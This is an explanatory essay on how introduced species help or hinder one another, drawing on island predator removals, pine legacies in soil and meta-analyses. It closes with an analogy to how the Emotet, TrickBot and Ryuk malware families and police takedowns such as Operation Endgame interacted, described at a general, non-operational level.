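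However, breeding success measures only the survival of eggs and chicks. Cats kill seabirds of every age, while rats mostly kill smaller prey. In a long-lived species that lays one egg a year, the death of a breeding adult harms the population more than several failed breeding seasons. The petrel population could therefore have benefited from the cats' removal even while more of its nests were failing.

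### How common is release?

*Niche partitioning in a guild of invasive mammalian predators* describes a removal experiment that produced a similar pattern among three introduced predators. Trappers removed 17 cats and 18 ferrets from one site in three weeks. Six months later, stoats appeared at 14% of the monitoring stations, where nobody had recorded any before. Some stoats may have moved in from outside, so this shows that they used the site more, not that there were more stoats overall.

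Rats don't always increase when cats are removed. On Terceira, in the Azores, the number of black rats seems to be unrelated to the number of cats, according to *Nest predation of Cory's shearwater Calonectrisborealis (Aves, Procellariiformes) by introduced mammals*. The researchers therefore expected that removing cats would help birds without increasing the rats. This forecast is based on a survey, which is weaker evidence than an actual removal. For example, cats might gather where rats are common, which could hide their effect on rat numbers.

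Removing an invader can also release a plant. After black rats were eradicated from Palmyra Atoll in the Pacific, native trees recovered, but so did introduced coconut palms, because rats had been eating their seeds. *An invasive appetite* puts the cost of controlling the palms at more than $2.2 million and argues that starting before the rats were gone would have been cheaper. It makes a similar forecast for Sand Island, where house mice eat the seeds of introduced plants.

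Even a native species can cause trouble after an invader is removed. Weka, native birds that ship rats preyed on and competed with, may have become more abundant on islands where managers eradicated the rats in the early 2000s. Weka eat the young of a burrowing seabird, the tītī. *Effects of a native avian predator* reports that tītī breeding success averaged 62% on one island, compared with 81% in 2003, when rats were still present. But according to the study, conditions at sea vary so much that comparing two single years reveals little.

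These cases don't show how often removals backfire. A removal that goes as planned attracts less attention than one that devastates a World Heritage site, and *An invasive appetite* notes that few studies have examined how rodent eradications affect other introduced species. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a full list of removals and would have to check the other invaders on each island, including islands where nobody noticed a problem.

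### Pines that change the soil

Removing a helper may not reduce the species it helped if the help outlasts the helper. Dickie and colleagues found this with lodgepole pines in Canterbury, New Zealand. They compared 24 plots in grassland and shrubland, each 20 meters square, where people had dealt with the pines in four different ways:

| Treatment of the pines | Available phosphorus (mg/kg) | Nitrate nitrogen (mg/kg) | Plant species per plot |
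|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled or cut as seedlings | 5.9 | 0.34 | 42 |
| Cut as saplings | 6.1 | 0.26 | 51 |
| Left to form a forest | 15 | 0.41 | 34 |
| Felled about three years earlier, after forming a forest | 19 | 5.8 | 35 |

Phosphorus was high under living pines as well as after felling, so the pines probably raised it. Nitrate was high only after felling. Workers had left the dead trees on the ground, and rotting needles and roots may have released the nitrogen. Nitrate also varied greatly among the five felled plots, so its average is uncertain.

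Two introduced grasses, common bent and sweet vernal grass, covered 22% and 12% of the ground in the felled plots. Felling lets in light, so some increase in grass compared with a dark pine forest is expected. Introduced grasses were also much more abundant than in the plots where people had removed pines as seedlings. Those plots were never dark, so extra light can't explain that difference, but changed soil or the disturbance of felling might.

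To test the soil separately, the team took cores from every plot and planted seedlings in them in a greenhouse. A grass and a sedge both grew larger in soil from the felled plots than in soil where pines had never grown up. Both are native to New Zealand, though, so the experiment shows that the soil favors grasslike plants in general, not that it favors introduced ones over natives. In the field, common bent may have gained the advantage because it spreads by underground stems and forms a dense turf, while the native grasses grow in separate tussocks.

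Fungal partners colonized 5 of 11 Douglas-fir seedlings in soil from plots where pines had formed a forest, compared with none of 12 in soil from the other plots. They colonized no seedlings of kānuka, a native tree that can also use such fungi. Douglas-fir seedlings with fungi tended to be larger, but those in the pine soils weren't significantly larger on average. This is evidence that Douglas-fir could invade more easily, but it doesn't show that it had, since the tree still covered less than 1% of the site.

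The team returned nine years after the felling and found no native plants regenerating. A later paper, *Legacy of pine invasion disrupts plant–soil feedback of native and non-native grasses*, suggests one reason. Researchers grew two native and two introduced grasses in soil that each species had already occupied. Where pines had not invaded, a grass tended to do worse in soil it had occupied itself than in soil another grass had occupied, which gives other species a chance to replace it. Where pines had invaded, this disadvantage disappeared or reversed, even after the pines were gone. A grass that gets established first may then be harder to displace.

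*Beyond Control* reports a similar result in Patagonia. Removing lodgepole pines partly restored light, moisture and temperature near the ground, but native plants showed no sign of recovery, and introduced plants increased in the steppe.

A biologist who removes invader A and sees invader B persist therefore can't conclude that A never helped B. To test that, the biologist needs to compare the site with a similar place A never invaded. Managers can limit the damage most easily by acting early. Plots where people removed pines as seedlings or saplings kept more plant species and avoided most of the changes in the soil.

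### Which invader to remove first

On Christmas Island, cats and black rats both threaten red-tailed tropicbirds, which nest on the ground. Managers began a cat eradication program there in 2010 and planned to eradicate rats afterwards, according to *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*. The order of removal could matter because cats also eat rats.

An example with invented numbers shows how. An island has 100 cats, 2,000 rats and a native seabird. Each cat kills 10 adult birds a year when there are rats to eat, and 30 when there are none. Every four rats kill one chick a year. Without cats, the rats increase to 10,000. Only one chick in four would have survived to breed, so the last column counts four dead chicks as one lost breeding bird.

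| Action | Adults killed per year | Chicks killed per year | Breeding birds lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither | 1,000 | 500 | 1,125 |
| Remove rats (the prey) first | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Remove cats (the predator) first | 0 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Remove both at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the rats first is the worst choice here, at least in the short run, because the hungry cats turn to birds. If 70 of the cats then starve, the yearly loss falls to 900, which is better than doing nothing, but thousands of adult birds may have died by then. Similarly, when Macquarie's managers planned for the cats, their main concern was that controlling rabbits without controlling cats would harm the remaining seabirds.

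Removing the cats first causes five times as many chick deaths as doing nothing, yet the birds lose fewer future breeders. But if half the chicks would have survived to breed, the birds would lose 1,250 future breeders either way. And if the rats increased more than ninefold instead of fivefold, removing the cats first would be worse than doing nothing, even with the original survival rate.

Removing the cats and their introduced prey at the same time is best for the birds, but it isn't always possible. When the Macquarie program began, nobody had a method for eradicating rabbits or rodents from an island that large. Waiting for one would have meant letting the cats kill seabirds for years. The managers removed the cats first and relied on the virus to control the rabbits, which was reasonable until the supply of virus ran out. Bergstrom and colleagues argued that managers could have put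 more effort into other ways of controlling rabbits as soon as people knew that production of the virus would stop.

Before deciding the order in which to remove invaders, a manager therefore needs to know what the predator eats in each season, what it would eat if its main prey vanished, and whether predators, food or disease limit that prey. The manager also needs to know whether each invader kills adults or young, how fast the prey can breed between operations, and whether the prey can be reliably controlled for that long. Stomach contents show only what the predator eats in each season. To investigate the rest, a manager could remove the predator from part of the island and compare it with an untouched part, as the trappers did with cats and ferrets.

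If two invaders help each other, a manager can start with whichever is cheaper to control, provided that neither is also suppressing a third invader.

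## How often invaders help each other: counts, experiments and meta-analyses

Whether invaders usually help or hinder each other matters to managers deciding which one to remove first. Since 1999, ecologists have pooled the results of many studies to find out, and they have reached very different answers. In one review, 63% of studies supported invasional meltdown, but in a larger analysis of plants, one invader helped another in only 12% of cases. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams counted different things.

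### The first counts

In their 1999 review, Simberloff and Von Holle made the first count of published interactions between introduced species and concluded that help was at least as common as harm. They noted that researchers had rarely determined whether these interactions affected whole populations. The count therefore mostly supports claim 1 in the first section, that one invader benefits individuals of another, rather than claim 2, that it raises the other's numbers.

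Von Holle told Sridhar that she did most of the searching, and that she or Simberloff phoned some of the researchers for details. She looked for interactions that would have big impacts, such as pigs that disturb the ground and spread the seeds of introduced plants. This kind of search can show that invaders help each other but not how often, because striking examples are easier to find than pairs of species that don't affect each other.

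In 2012, Jeschke and colleagues compared six prominent hypotheses about invasions and found that meltdown had the most support. But meltdown could rank first even if most invaders don't help each other.

### 150 studies, not 876

Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues (2017), in *Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown*, screened 637 papers that cited the 1999 review and found 150 that reported an interaction between introduced species. They scored a study as supporting meltdown if the interaction benefited one or both species, as questioning it if the effect was negative, and as undecided if the results were mixed. By this measure, 95 studies (63%) supported meltdown, 35 (23%) questioned it and 20 (13%) were undecided.

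Braga and colleagues found 95 studies that supported meltdown. In their 2025 review, Ricciardi and Simberloff mistakenly write that Braga's team found 876 published studies that substantially supported it. In the paper by Braga and colleagues, 876 is the number of times other publications had cited the 1999 review by May 2017, and a citation can be a passing mention or a criticism.

Even that number probably overstates how often invaders help each other, because ecologists who see one invader helping another have more reason to cite the 1999 review than those who see two introduced crayfish fighting. Most of the studies also had other aims. For example, researchers who wanted to know which birds spread the seeds of an invasive shrub found that one of the important species was introduced.

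The level of support varied with what the researchers studied:

| What the researchers studied | Studies | Supported meltdown | Questioned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect in one direction only | 58 | 74% | 16% |
| Effects in both directions | 34 | 53% | 41% |
| Three or more interacting species | 58 | 59% | 21% |
| Food and other resources | 26 | 85% | 0% |
| Survival, growth or reproduction | 50 | 48% | 36% |
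| Abundance, density or biomass | 75 | 59% | 24% |

The first three rows divide all 150 studies by type of interaction, and the last three cover the most common measurements. No study of resources counted against meltdown. The resource category includes predation and grazing, so a study can support meltdown by showing that an introduced fish eats an introduced mussel, even if the number of fish does not increase. When researchers measured survival, growth or reproduction, the studies in support did not clearly outnumber those against. The same was true when each species affected the other, where you would expect to find mutualism (claim 3).

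Braga and colleagues also gave each study a weight, so that the evidence they considered most important counted for more:

w = m × √n × i × j

Here m is a score for the research method, n is the number of introduced species studied, i is a score for the type of interaction, and j is a score for the ecological level, from individuals up to ecosystems. A field observation of one species affecting individuals of another gets 2 × √2 × 1 × 1, or about 3. A field experiment on four interacting species that measures changes in a whole ecosystem gets 8 × √4 × 8 × 8, or 1,024.

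The weights barely changed the overall support for meltdown, but they changed some comparisons a lot. They lowered support in studies of vertebrates from 63% to 39% and raised support in fresh water from 47% to 70%. They also explain most of the result mentioned in the section on pines and figs, that invaders with a shared past provide weaker evidence for meltdown. With the weights, 31% of studies of such species supported meltdown, compared with 58% for species with no shared past. Without them, the figures were 58% and 60%. Braga and colleagues acknowledge that the exact weights are somewhat arbitrary, so the weighted difference is a poor reason to conclude that a shared past makes help less likely.

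The sample was uneven too. Almost two-thirds of the studies took place on land, and plants and invertebrates appeared far more often than vertebrates. Field observations were more common than field experiments.

### Animals mostly ignore or hinder each other

Jackson (2015), in *Interactions among multiple invasive animals*, asked more narrowly how well an invasive animal does with and without a second invader. She found 57 comparisons with enough data for a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the sizes of effects from many studies. For each comparison, she calculated Hedges' d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the measurements, with a correction for small samples.

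On average, the animals did worse by about two-thirds of a standard deviation when the second invader was present (d = −0.69, 95% confidence interval −1.19 to −0.21), which is invasional interference. But the average effect was clearly negative only in controlled experiments (−0.97). In field studies it was −0.27, and the confidence interval included zero. Animals in a tank can't move away from each other, so part of the harm may come from confinement.

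Jackson also classified 179 effects by direction, including many from papers without enough data for the meta-analysis. Of these, 46% were neutral, 39% negative and 16% positive. In fresh water, nearly half of the positive effects involved zebra mussels helping other invaders that live on the bottom. This supports the view that one influential species provides much of the help between invaders in the Great Lakes.

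Counting the directions of effects this way is called vote counting. It gives a barely detectable effect the same weight as one that transforms a forest, and it usually treats a result as neutral if the study was too small to detect an effect. Meta-analysis avoids both problems by using the size of each effect and giving precise studies more weight, though the average can hide big differences between cases.

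### Do two invaders do more harm than the sum of their effects?

Jackson's second meta-analysis tested for synergy. It covered 45 measurements from 15 papers that compared native species with no invader, with each of two invaders alone, and with both together. The joint effect was about the sum of the separate ones in 58% of cases, smaller in 38%, and larger in only 4% (two cases). On average, two invaders together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

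Jackson suggests that this happens because one invader may already have removed the native species that are sensitive to both. The arithmetic also makes this result likely. Suppose a pond has 100 native snails, and either of two introduced crayfish species alone would kill 60. The sum of their separate effects is 120 dead snails, so even if the two species together killed all 100, their joint effect would be smaller than the sum. Comparing the joint effect with the sum therefore can't detect synergy when each invader is very destructive by itself.

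Of these 45 measurements, 43 came from aquatic systems, and all 45 involved pairs of animals. The test therefore couldn't detect synergy like that between the mosquito and the malaria parasite in Hawaii.

### Plants in pots and plots

Earlier reviews of introduced plants reached conclusions similar to Jackson's. She cites Kuebbing and Nuñez (2015) as finding that introduced plants most often have neutral or negative effects on each other. He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Neutral interactions among non‐native plants are common*, built on this work and on a meta-analysis by Golivets and Wallin, using a larger dataset.

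They began with a field survey of 3,039 one-square-meter plots in two mountain regions of central China. They found two or more introduced plant species in 1,189 of the plots (39.1%). All the other plots had exactly one, so the percentage applies only to land that is already invaded. The survey shows that introduced plants often grow side by side, but not whether they help each other.

To find that out, the team gathered 4,415 observations from 122 experiments, a term they use broadly enough to include some field surveys. They compared how well a plant did with another introduced species and without it, using the log response ratio:

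ln(performance with the other species / performance without it)

The logarithm of a ratio of 1 is zero, so help is positive and harm is negative. Doubling a plant's growth gives +0.69 and halving it gives −0.69, so proportional gains and losses count equally.

The average was −0.198, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.291 to −0.105. Undoing the logarithm gives e^−0.198, or about 0.82, so a plant that would have weighed 100 grams weighs 82 grams, a loss of 18%. The ends of the interval correspond to losses of 25% and 10%.

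He and colleagues then sorted the observations by whether each one's 95% confidence interval was below zero, above zero or included zero. They classed 3,088 (69.9%) as neutral, 807 (18.3%) as competitive and 520 (11.8%) as facilitative. If no plant affected any other, chance would put about 110 observations in each of the competitive and facilitative groups, so at least some of the facilitation is probably real.

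There were signs of publication bias, but the team calculated that it would take 955,589 unpublished results with no effect to make the average nonsignificant. The true average is therefore unlikely to be zero, though it could be closer to zero than −0.198.

### What "neutral" means

A neutral result can mean that two plants don't affect each other, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. Suppose a researcher grows five pots of a plant with a second invader and five without, and the standard deviation in each group is 40% of the average. The standard error of the log response ratio is then

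√(0.4²/5 + 0.4²/5) ≈ 0.25

and the confidence interval extends about 0.5 in each direction. The researcher can detect only a loss of more than 39% or a gain of more than 64%. If the second invader really does reduce growth by 18%, an experiment of this size will class it as neutral about seven times in eight. With 50 pots in each group, the researcher would detect the loss about 70% of the time.

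The experimental design also matters. About 82% of the observations came from replacement designs, in which every pot holds the same number of plants and the researcher swaps some for another species. These designs test whether a plant does better beside another invader than beside its own kind. Grosholz made a similar comparison with gem clams and native clams. In an addition design, the researcher adds the second species without removing any of the first.

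| Design | Competitive | Facilitative |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| Addition | 34.0% | 2.2% |

Going by the percentages, about 437 of the 520 cases of facilitation came from replacement designs. Many of them may show only that the other invader was a weaker competitor than the plant's own species. Weaker competition could help explain why invaders grow side by side, but it doesn't mean that a plant benefits from the other invader. A neutral result in a replacement design may mean that the two species compete as strongly with each other as each does with itself.

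The percentages also depend heavily on a few large experiments, because each observation has equal weight in a simple count. Fifteen European experiments provided 2,844 of the observations, or 64%.

### Why surveys find more help than experiments

He and colleagues included 93 observations from surveys that compared an introduced plant growing alone with the same species growing near another invader. Of these, 36.6% were facilitative, compared with 11.2% of those from experiments where researchers controlled which plants grew together.

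Shared conditions could produce this difference. If two weeds grow well in damp, disturbed soil beside a road, each will grow best where the other is common, even if they compete. But some of the extra help may be real, because plants in the field may have lived together for years and may share pollinators or shade, while most of the experiments lasted less than a year.

In *Facilitation and Competition among Invasive Plants*, Wundrow, Carrillo and colleagues (2012) used both a survey and an experiment to study two plants that have invaded Armand Bayou, a slow-moving Texas waterway. Alligatorweed is rooted at the bank, while water hyacinth floats. In a survey of 104 points along the shore, places with more of one plant tended to have more of the other. That looks like mutual help, and one plausible mechanism is that alligatorweed can trap drifting hyacinth that would otherwise wash out to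 sea and die.

For the experiment, Wundrow and colleagues marked out 16 plots and removed alligatorweed, floating plants, both or neither. They repeated the removals over eight weeks and measured how much each plant grew or came back. Alligatorweed made it harder for new patches of hyacinth to establish but increased the growth of existing ones, and its overall effect on hyacinth was positive. Hyacinth reduced the growth of alligatorweed. The survey alone couldn't have shown that these effects ran in opposite directions. The researchers warned that removing hyacinth might let alligatorweed spread.

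### What pots leave out

Glasshouse experiments provided 86% of the observations in the analysis by He and colleagues. Two plants in a pot need the same light, water and nutrients, so competition is likely. The strongest cases of help in earlier sections involve species with different needs, such as ants and scale insects or pines and fungi. A trial of one plant against another can't detect such partnerships, and it leaves out the fires, grazing animals and pollinators through which one plant might help another outdoors.

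Even among plants, the effect depended on whether the neighbor fixed nitrogen. Nitrogen-fixing neighbors helped in 16.7% of observations and competed in 9.3%, while other neighbors helped in 11.1% and competed in 19.7%. This fits what Von Holle saw under black locust on Cape Cod, and makes it more plausible that firetree helps other introduced plants in Hawaii.

Some experiments also tested whether one invader helps another by changing the soil. Researchers grew one invader in soil where another had already grown, so the two never competed directly. On average, the earlier plant made no difference, and facilitation was less common (6.8%) than in the other experiments (12.1%). Soil changes can matter in particular cases, as with lodgepole pines in New Zealand, but they don't seem to help most introduced plants.

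### More invaders at once

Experiments on pairs of invaders can't show whether invaders help each other more as the number of species grows. He et al. found that two or three introduced species growing together did worse than a single species alone. Four species together showed no clear effect, but eight or more showed strong facilitation, with performance 173% higher than with two species.

This result supports meltdown more than any other in the analysis, but it rests on little data. Only 14 experiments used three or more introduced species, and they produced 139 of the 4,415 observations. Different experiments also used different species, so those with eight species may have differed from the rest in more than the number of species.

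When an experiment reported only a combined figure for all its introduced plants, He and colleagues used that figure. A mixture of eight species is more likely than a pair to include one very vigorous species. If that species takes over, the combined growth rises even though no species has helped another. Ecologists call this a selection effect, and He and colleagues mention it as one possible explanation. To rule it out, researchers would need to measure each species separately and also grow the most vigorous one alone.

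Native plants did worse as the number of introduced species rose, but they did no worse in experiments where the invaders did better together. The harm from additional invaders therefore didn't appear to depend on their helping each other, though few of the experiments measured native plants.

### Why the counts disagree

| Synthesis | What it counted | Help | Neutral or undecided | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
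| Braga and colleagues | 150 studies of any introduced species | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Jackson | 179 effects of one animal on another | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| He and colleagues | 4,415 observations of plants | 12% | 70% | 18% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A study of an introduced bee visiting an introduced flower would count as support in the first row but couldn't appear in either of the others. Braga and colleagues counted studies that found help, drawn from papers that cited the meltdown hypothesis. Jackson and He's team each included many pairs of species likely to compete for the same resources.

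The low percentages in the last two rows are good evidence against generalized facilitation, the original form of the hypothesis. If a negative average effect also applied to establishment, c in the toy model from the first section would be negative, and each new species would make the next one slightly less likely to succeed.

Reviews that find help to be rare are much weaker evidence against keystone facilitation, where one invader does most of the helping. Suppose 20 introduced species live on an island and one of them helps each of the other 19. Those 19 effects are only 5% of the 380 possible one-way effects among the 20 species. A review could correctly report that help is rare there, even if that one species had transformed the island.

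### Few tests of acceleration

None of these percentages measures whether invasions speed up (claim 5). Braga and colleagues found almost no studies with information on invasion rates. Only 21 of their 150 studies looked at whole communities, and 10 of those measured the number of species. Even then, finding more introduced species beneath an invasive shrub than beneath native shrubs doesn't show that the number is rising faster over time.

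Comparing the order in which species arrive is a more direct test of meltdown, which predicts that earlier invaders will help later ones. In 2016, Von Holle told Sridhar that an experiment would be the best way to study this, but that she hadn't seen one. He and colleagues' data include experiments in which researchers planted one invader before another. Plants that went in first suffered from competition in 4.9% of observations, compared with 17.9% for those planted at the same time as their neighbors and 33.2% for those planted later. Among these plants, an established invader tends to hold back the next one. But a head start of a few weeks in a pot is very different from one of decades in a forest, where the first invader has time to change the soil or bring on fires.

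Long records avoid that problem. In *Positive interactions of native species melt invasional meltdown over long-term plant succession*, Yin, Meiners and colleagues (2022) examined interactions between pairs of species using more than 50 years of data on changes in plant communities. Judging by the title, they think positive interactions involving native plants work against meltdown. Most experiments on introduced plants don't include native ones.

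The most direct attempt to measure acceleration is a 2020 study of forests in the northeastern United States. Collins, Copenheaver and colleagues (2016), in *Drivers of native communities change*, had described meltdown as a spiral in which early invaders help later ones until the community reaches a tipping point. In the 2020 study, Collins and her colleagues tested this idea with U.S. Forest Service records from 963 plots in 11 states. In plots that crews remeasured after four or five years, the number and cover of invasive plants had generally increased. The number of invasive species grew faster in plots that started with more of them, which the team interpreted as support for meltdown. Ricciardi and Simberloff cite the study as a possible exception to their statement that ecologists have rarely demonstrated acceleration.

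Help among invaders would produce this pattern, but differences between the plots could produce it too. Suppose a roadside plot gains two introduced species every five years, a plot deep in the forest gains one every ten years, and no species helps another. After 20 years, the roadside plot has eight introduced species and the forest plot has two. A researcher who starts measuring then will find that the plot with more invaders gains them faster, even though neither plot's rate has increased.

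Such differences are likely in real forests. Golivets, Woodall and Wallin (2020), in *Functional form and interactions of the drivers of understory non-native plant invasions*, note that many regional, landscape and local factors drive introduced plants into northern U.S. forests, and that researchers have rarely analyzed them together. Comparing plots with similar soil, climate and distance from roads would remove some of these differences. Measuring each plot at least three times would be better still, because two measurements give only one rate of gain, and a third would show whether that rate had increased as invaders accumulated. Researchers could then remove the most common invaders from some plots and see whether fewer new ones established there.

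## Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk: how malware families help each other

Ecologists usually have to infer from counts and surveys that one invader helped another invade. Computer security researchers can sometimes observe this directly by running captured malware (malicious software) on an isolated machine and recording what it downloads. In one particularly well-documented sequence, from 2018 to 2020, three pieces of malware entered many organizations' networks in the same order: Emotet, then TrickBot, then Ryuk.

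### One program's foothold, another's opening

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program that stole from bank customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. By 2017 its operators had removed the part that robbed accounts and were installing other criminals' malware for a fee, according to *The malware-as-a-service Emotet* (2021), a report by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. One estimate put the price at about $2,000. The operators may also have taken a share of their customers' profits.

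Emotet usually arrived by email and added the infected computer to a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely, typically without the owners noticing. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint press release with Europol, calls Emotet a "door opener" and says that criminals sold other groups the access it gained.

TrickBot often came next. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2019) describes how it collected passwords, spread through the network and let the attackers see what the data was worth. Ryuk came last. It is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The attackers launched it on the computers whose loss would cause the most disruption.

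Ryuk needed this help because it couldn't spread through a network by itself, at least until a self-spreading version turned up in early 2021. CERT-FR's *Le rançongiciel Ryuk* (2021) reports that one group of Ryuk users had taken two to five days to get from first infection to encryption, but had cut that to three hours.

### Did Ryuk need Emotet?

The Canadian alert described Ryuk as relying on Emotet to get in first, which would make it a secondary invader in the strict sense. But the later French report lists several other routes. TrickBot also delivered Ryuk without Emotet. From mid-September 2020 another program, BazarLoader, probably written by the same group as TrickBot, seemed to take over. In some cases the French agency handled, attackers got in through a service exposed to the internet and moved around with stolen passwords.

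Ryuk's operators therefore needed someone to supply access, but they didn't depend on any particular supplier. In the terms of the first section, their need for access was obligate, but their reliance on Emotet was facultative.

Emotet's operators also ran something like an accidental removal experiment when they stopped work from February to July 2020. Attacks involving TrickBot reportedly became rarer that March, or even stopped for a while, and in July Emotet infections were again followed by TrickBot. You would expect this if Emotet was raising TrickBot's numbers (claim 2). However, TrickBot's group apparently began distributing BazarLoader in March, so a change of tools may explain part of the drop.

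### The takedown and the return

In January 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers. According to the FBI affidavit in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), infected computers contacted the botnet about every fifteen minutes and downloaded updates. Police replaced one of the update files with their own, which cut the computers off from the criminals and connected them to police servers.

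Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, more than 45,000 of them in the United States. By February 19, only about 2,000 of the American computers, roughly 4%, had received the police file. The rest may have been switched off, already cleaned or still infected. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, German police used the captured servers to uninstall Emotet from infected machines on April 25.

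The police file removed Emotet but not other malware that had come in through it. TrickBot could therefore remain on a computer, much as the soil in New Zealand stayed rich in nutrients after people felled the pines.

On November 14, 2021, researchers saw several TrickBot botnets sending infected computers a command to download a new file. They ran the file on test machines and detected Emotet (cyber.wtf, 2021). It had apparently been compiled just before it was sent out. G DATA (2021), the security company they worked with, thought the takedown had permanently destroyed Emotet's own botnet and that Emotet was now using TrickBot's. Emotet was soon sending spam again, and ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) reported that its infrastructure was growing rapidly.

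### Is the relation mutual?

Emotet installed TrickBot on infected computers before the takedown, and TrickBot installed Emotet afterward. The evidence that one family increased the other's population is stronger for TrickBot's help to Emotet, because Emotet no longer had a working botnet and its first new infections came through TrickBot. TrickBot had always had other ways to spread, so it is harder to say how many of its infections came through Emotet.

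The answer also depends on whether you count programs or people. Before 2021, Emotet's operators earned money from TrickBot's, but having TrickBot on a computer didn't help Emotet infect more computers. Ryuk probably harmed both earlier programs, since the owner learns from the ransom note that something is wrong. The Canadian alert advised anyone who found Ryuk to search for Emotet and TrickBot too. For the programs, Ryuk's arrival looks more like exploitation (+/−) than mutualism, although the people behind all three could profit.

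They may not have been separate groups, either. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers who believed that the operators of Conti, a ransomware that had followed the same route as Ryuk since July 2020, greatly influenced Emotet's return. Prosecutors later charged four men over both TrickBot and Conti, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Multiple Foreign Nationals Charged in Connection with Trickbot Malware and Conti Ransomware*. These are allegations, but if they are true, TrickBot's help to Conti was largely one organization using two of its own tools, rather than a mutualism between separate groups.

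Emotet and TrickBot are therefore a good example of mutual help (claim 3) between their operators. The programs also helped each other, but at different times and only because people arranged it.

### Services that many gangs share

CERT-FR names at least 11 malware families that Emotet installed, including Dridex, IcedID and QakBot. Some of these then installed ransomware of their own, so Emotet's help extended along several chains of infection (claim 4).

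Ransomware gangs can also buy most of the other things they need:

- Access brokers break into networks and sell the way in. A gang that has already attacked a victim can do the same, and DIGIT reports a government warning that such sales allow follow-on attacks.
- Markets for stolen credentials sell passwords, which programs such as StealC collect from infected computers.
- "Bulletproof" hosting firms rent out servers for illegal material and ignore complaints. ANSSI's *Common Situational Picture 2021* (2021) adds that they keep their customers anonymous.
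- Money launderers move the proceeds. The TrickBot indictment describes stolen funds passing through bank accounts that the defendants and their associates supplied.

Each of these suppliers resembles a keystone facilitator, like zebra mussels in the Great Lakes, because it can help many invaders at once. But a supplier is a keystone only if its customers do worse without it. Emotet was gone for most of 2021, yet the FBI found that Conti hit more critical infrastructure that year than any other ransomware. Conti clearly didn't depend on Emotet, though it might have done even more damage with Emotet's help. The access-brokering trade as a whole may still be a keystone, even if no single broker is.

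A botnet's customers can easily move to another botnet. Necurs, which predates Emotet's dominance, distributed 90% of the malware sent by email worldwide from 2016 to 2019, according to CERT-FR. Several of its customers, including the operators of Dridex and TrickBot, seem to have switched to Emotet because they wanted more targeted attacks. After they left, Necurs sent only unsophisticated spam until its takedown.

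### What Operation Endgame removed

Since 2024, an international police campaign called Operation Endgame has targeted the suppliers, especially the malware that gives criminals their first access to a computer. Fortune (2024) reported the first results. Eurojust reported later ones in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*, *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), and CPO Magazine named the November 2025 targets.

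| Action | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Botnets | 4 arrests; more than 100 servers and 2,000 internet domains |
| May 2025 | Seven families, including TrickBot and Qakbot | More than 300 servers; €3 million in cryptocurrency; warrants for 20 people |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT and Elysium | Infrastructure behind hundreds of thousands of infections |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC and Amadey | 326 servers and 142 domains; 27 million sets of stolen data recovered |

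In the June 2026 action, authorities also cleaned nearly 15,000 websites that criminals had been using to spread SocGholish through fake browser updates, according to Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure*.

These figures measure what police removed, not whether fewer people became victims. A conservation agency that reported only how many rats it had poisoned would leave a similar question open. The campaign's own website, Operation Endgame, provides a useful baseline by reporting that Microsoft linked Amadey and StealC to more than 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May 2026. Counting infections the same way a month and a year after the takedown would show how much it achieved and how long the effect lasted. The count should include rival programs, in case criminals switched to them.

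France's cybersecurity agency handled about as many ransomware attacks in 2024 as in 2023 (CERT-FR, 2025). This is weak evidence that Endgame did not reduce ransomware, because the first action came in late May, the figure covers only one country's caseload, and attacks might otherwise have risen. Ransom payments are an even less direct measure of infections, since they can fall just because more victims refuse to pay.

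### How fast substitutes appear

Malware families have often returned, or given way to successors, after losing their servers. The dates in the two CERT-FR reports on Emotet and Ryuk, together with a 2021 review by Cert-IST, allow some rough comparisons:

| Malware disrupted | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | Dridex, Dyre and the first version of Emotet | Two weeks to a month |
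| Dyre, November 2015 | TrickBot | About a year |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | TrickBot again | Four months or less |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Emotet again | Ten months |

In 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* announced the end of a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, but Operation Endgame targeted Qakbot again in May 2025. The operation also targeted TrickBot, which the department had described as taken down in 2022.

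The same people were behind many of the successors. Former members of the group behind GameOver Zeus ran both Dridex and Emotet, and TrickBot's group reportedly included people who had worked on Dyre. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas that success depends less on seizing servers than on detaining the main people for a long time.

A malware family also takes longer to return than its customers take to find another supplier. A ransomware gang can switch immediately if another supplier has spare capacity. Suppose a gang buys 10 break-ins a month from each of four brokers, and each broker could supply up to 14. If police shut down one broker, the other three can still supply all 40. The gang also still gets 40 if police shut down three brokers one at a time and a replacement appears before each new takedown. But if police shut down three simultaneously, the gang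 gets only 14 a month until replacements appear.

The numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense to disrupt seven malware families in one week, as Operation Endgame did in 2025. Yellow crazy ants on Christmas Island pose a similar problem because they can get honeydew from several kinds of scale insect.

### Malware that shuts others out

Some malware does the opposite of Emotet and keeps other malware off the computers it infects. The Welchia worm of 2003 deleted an earlier worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms used. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, blocked the flaw it had used to get in. SpyEye, a banking program, offered its users an option to remove its rival Zeus. Mirai, which infected cameras and home routers in 2016, shut down competing malware and closed the remote-login services that others could use to get in.

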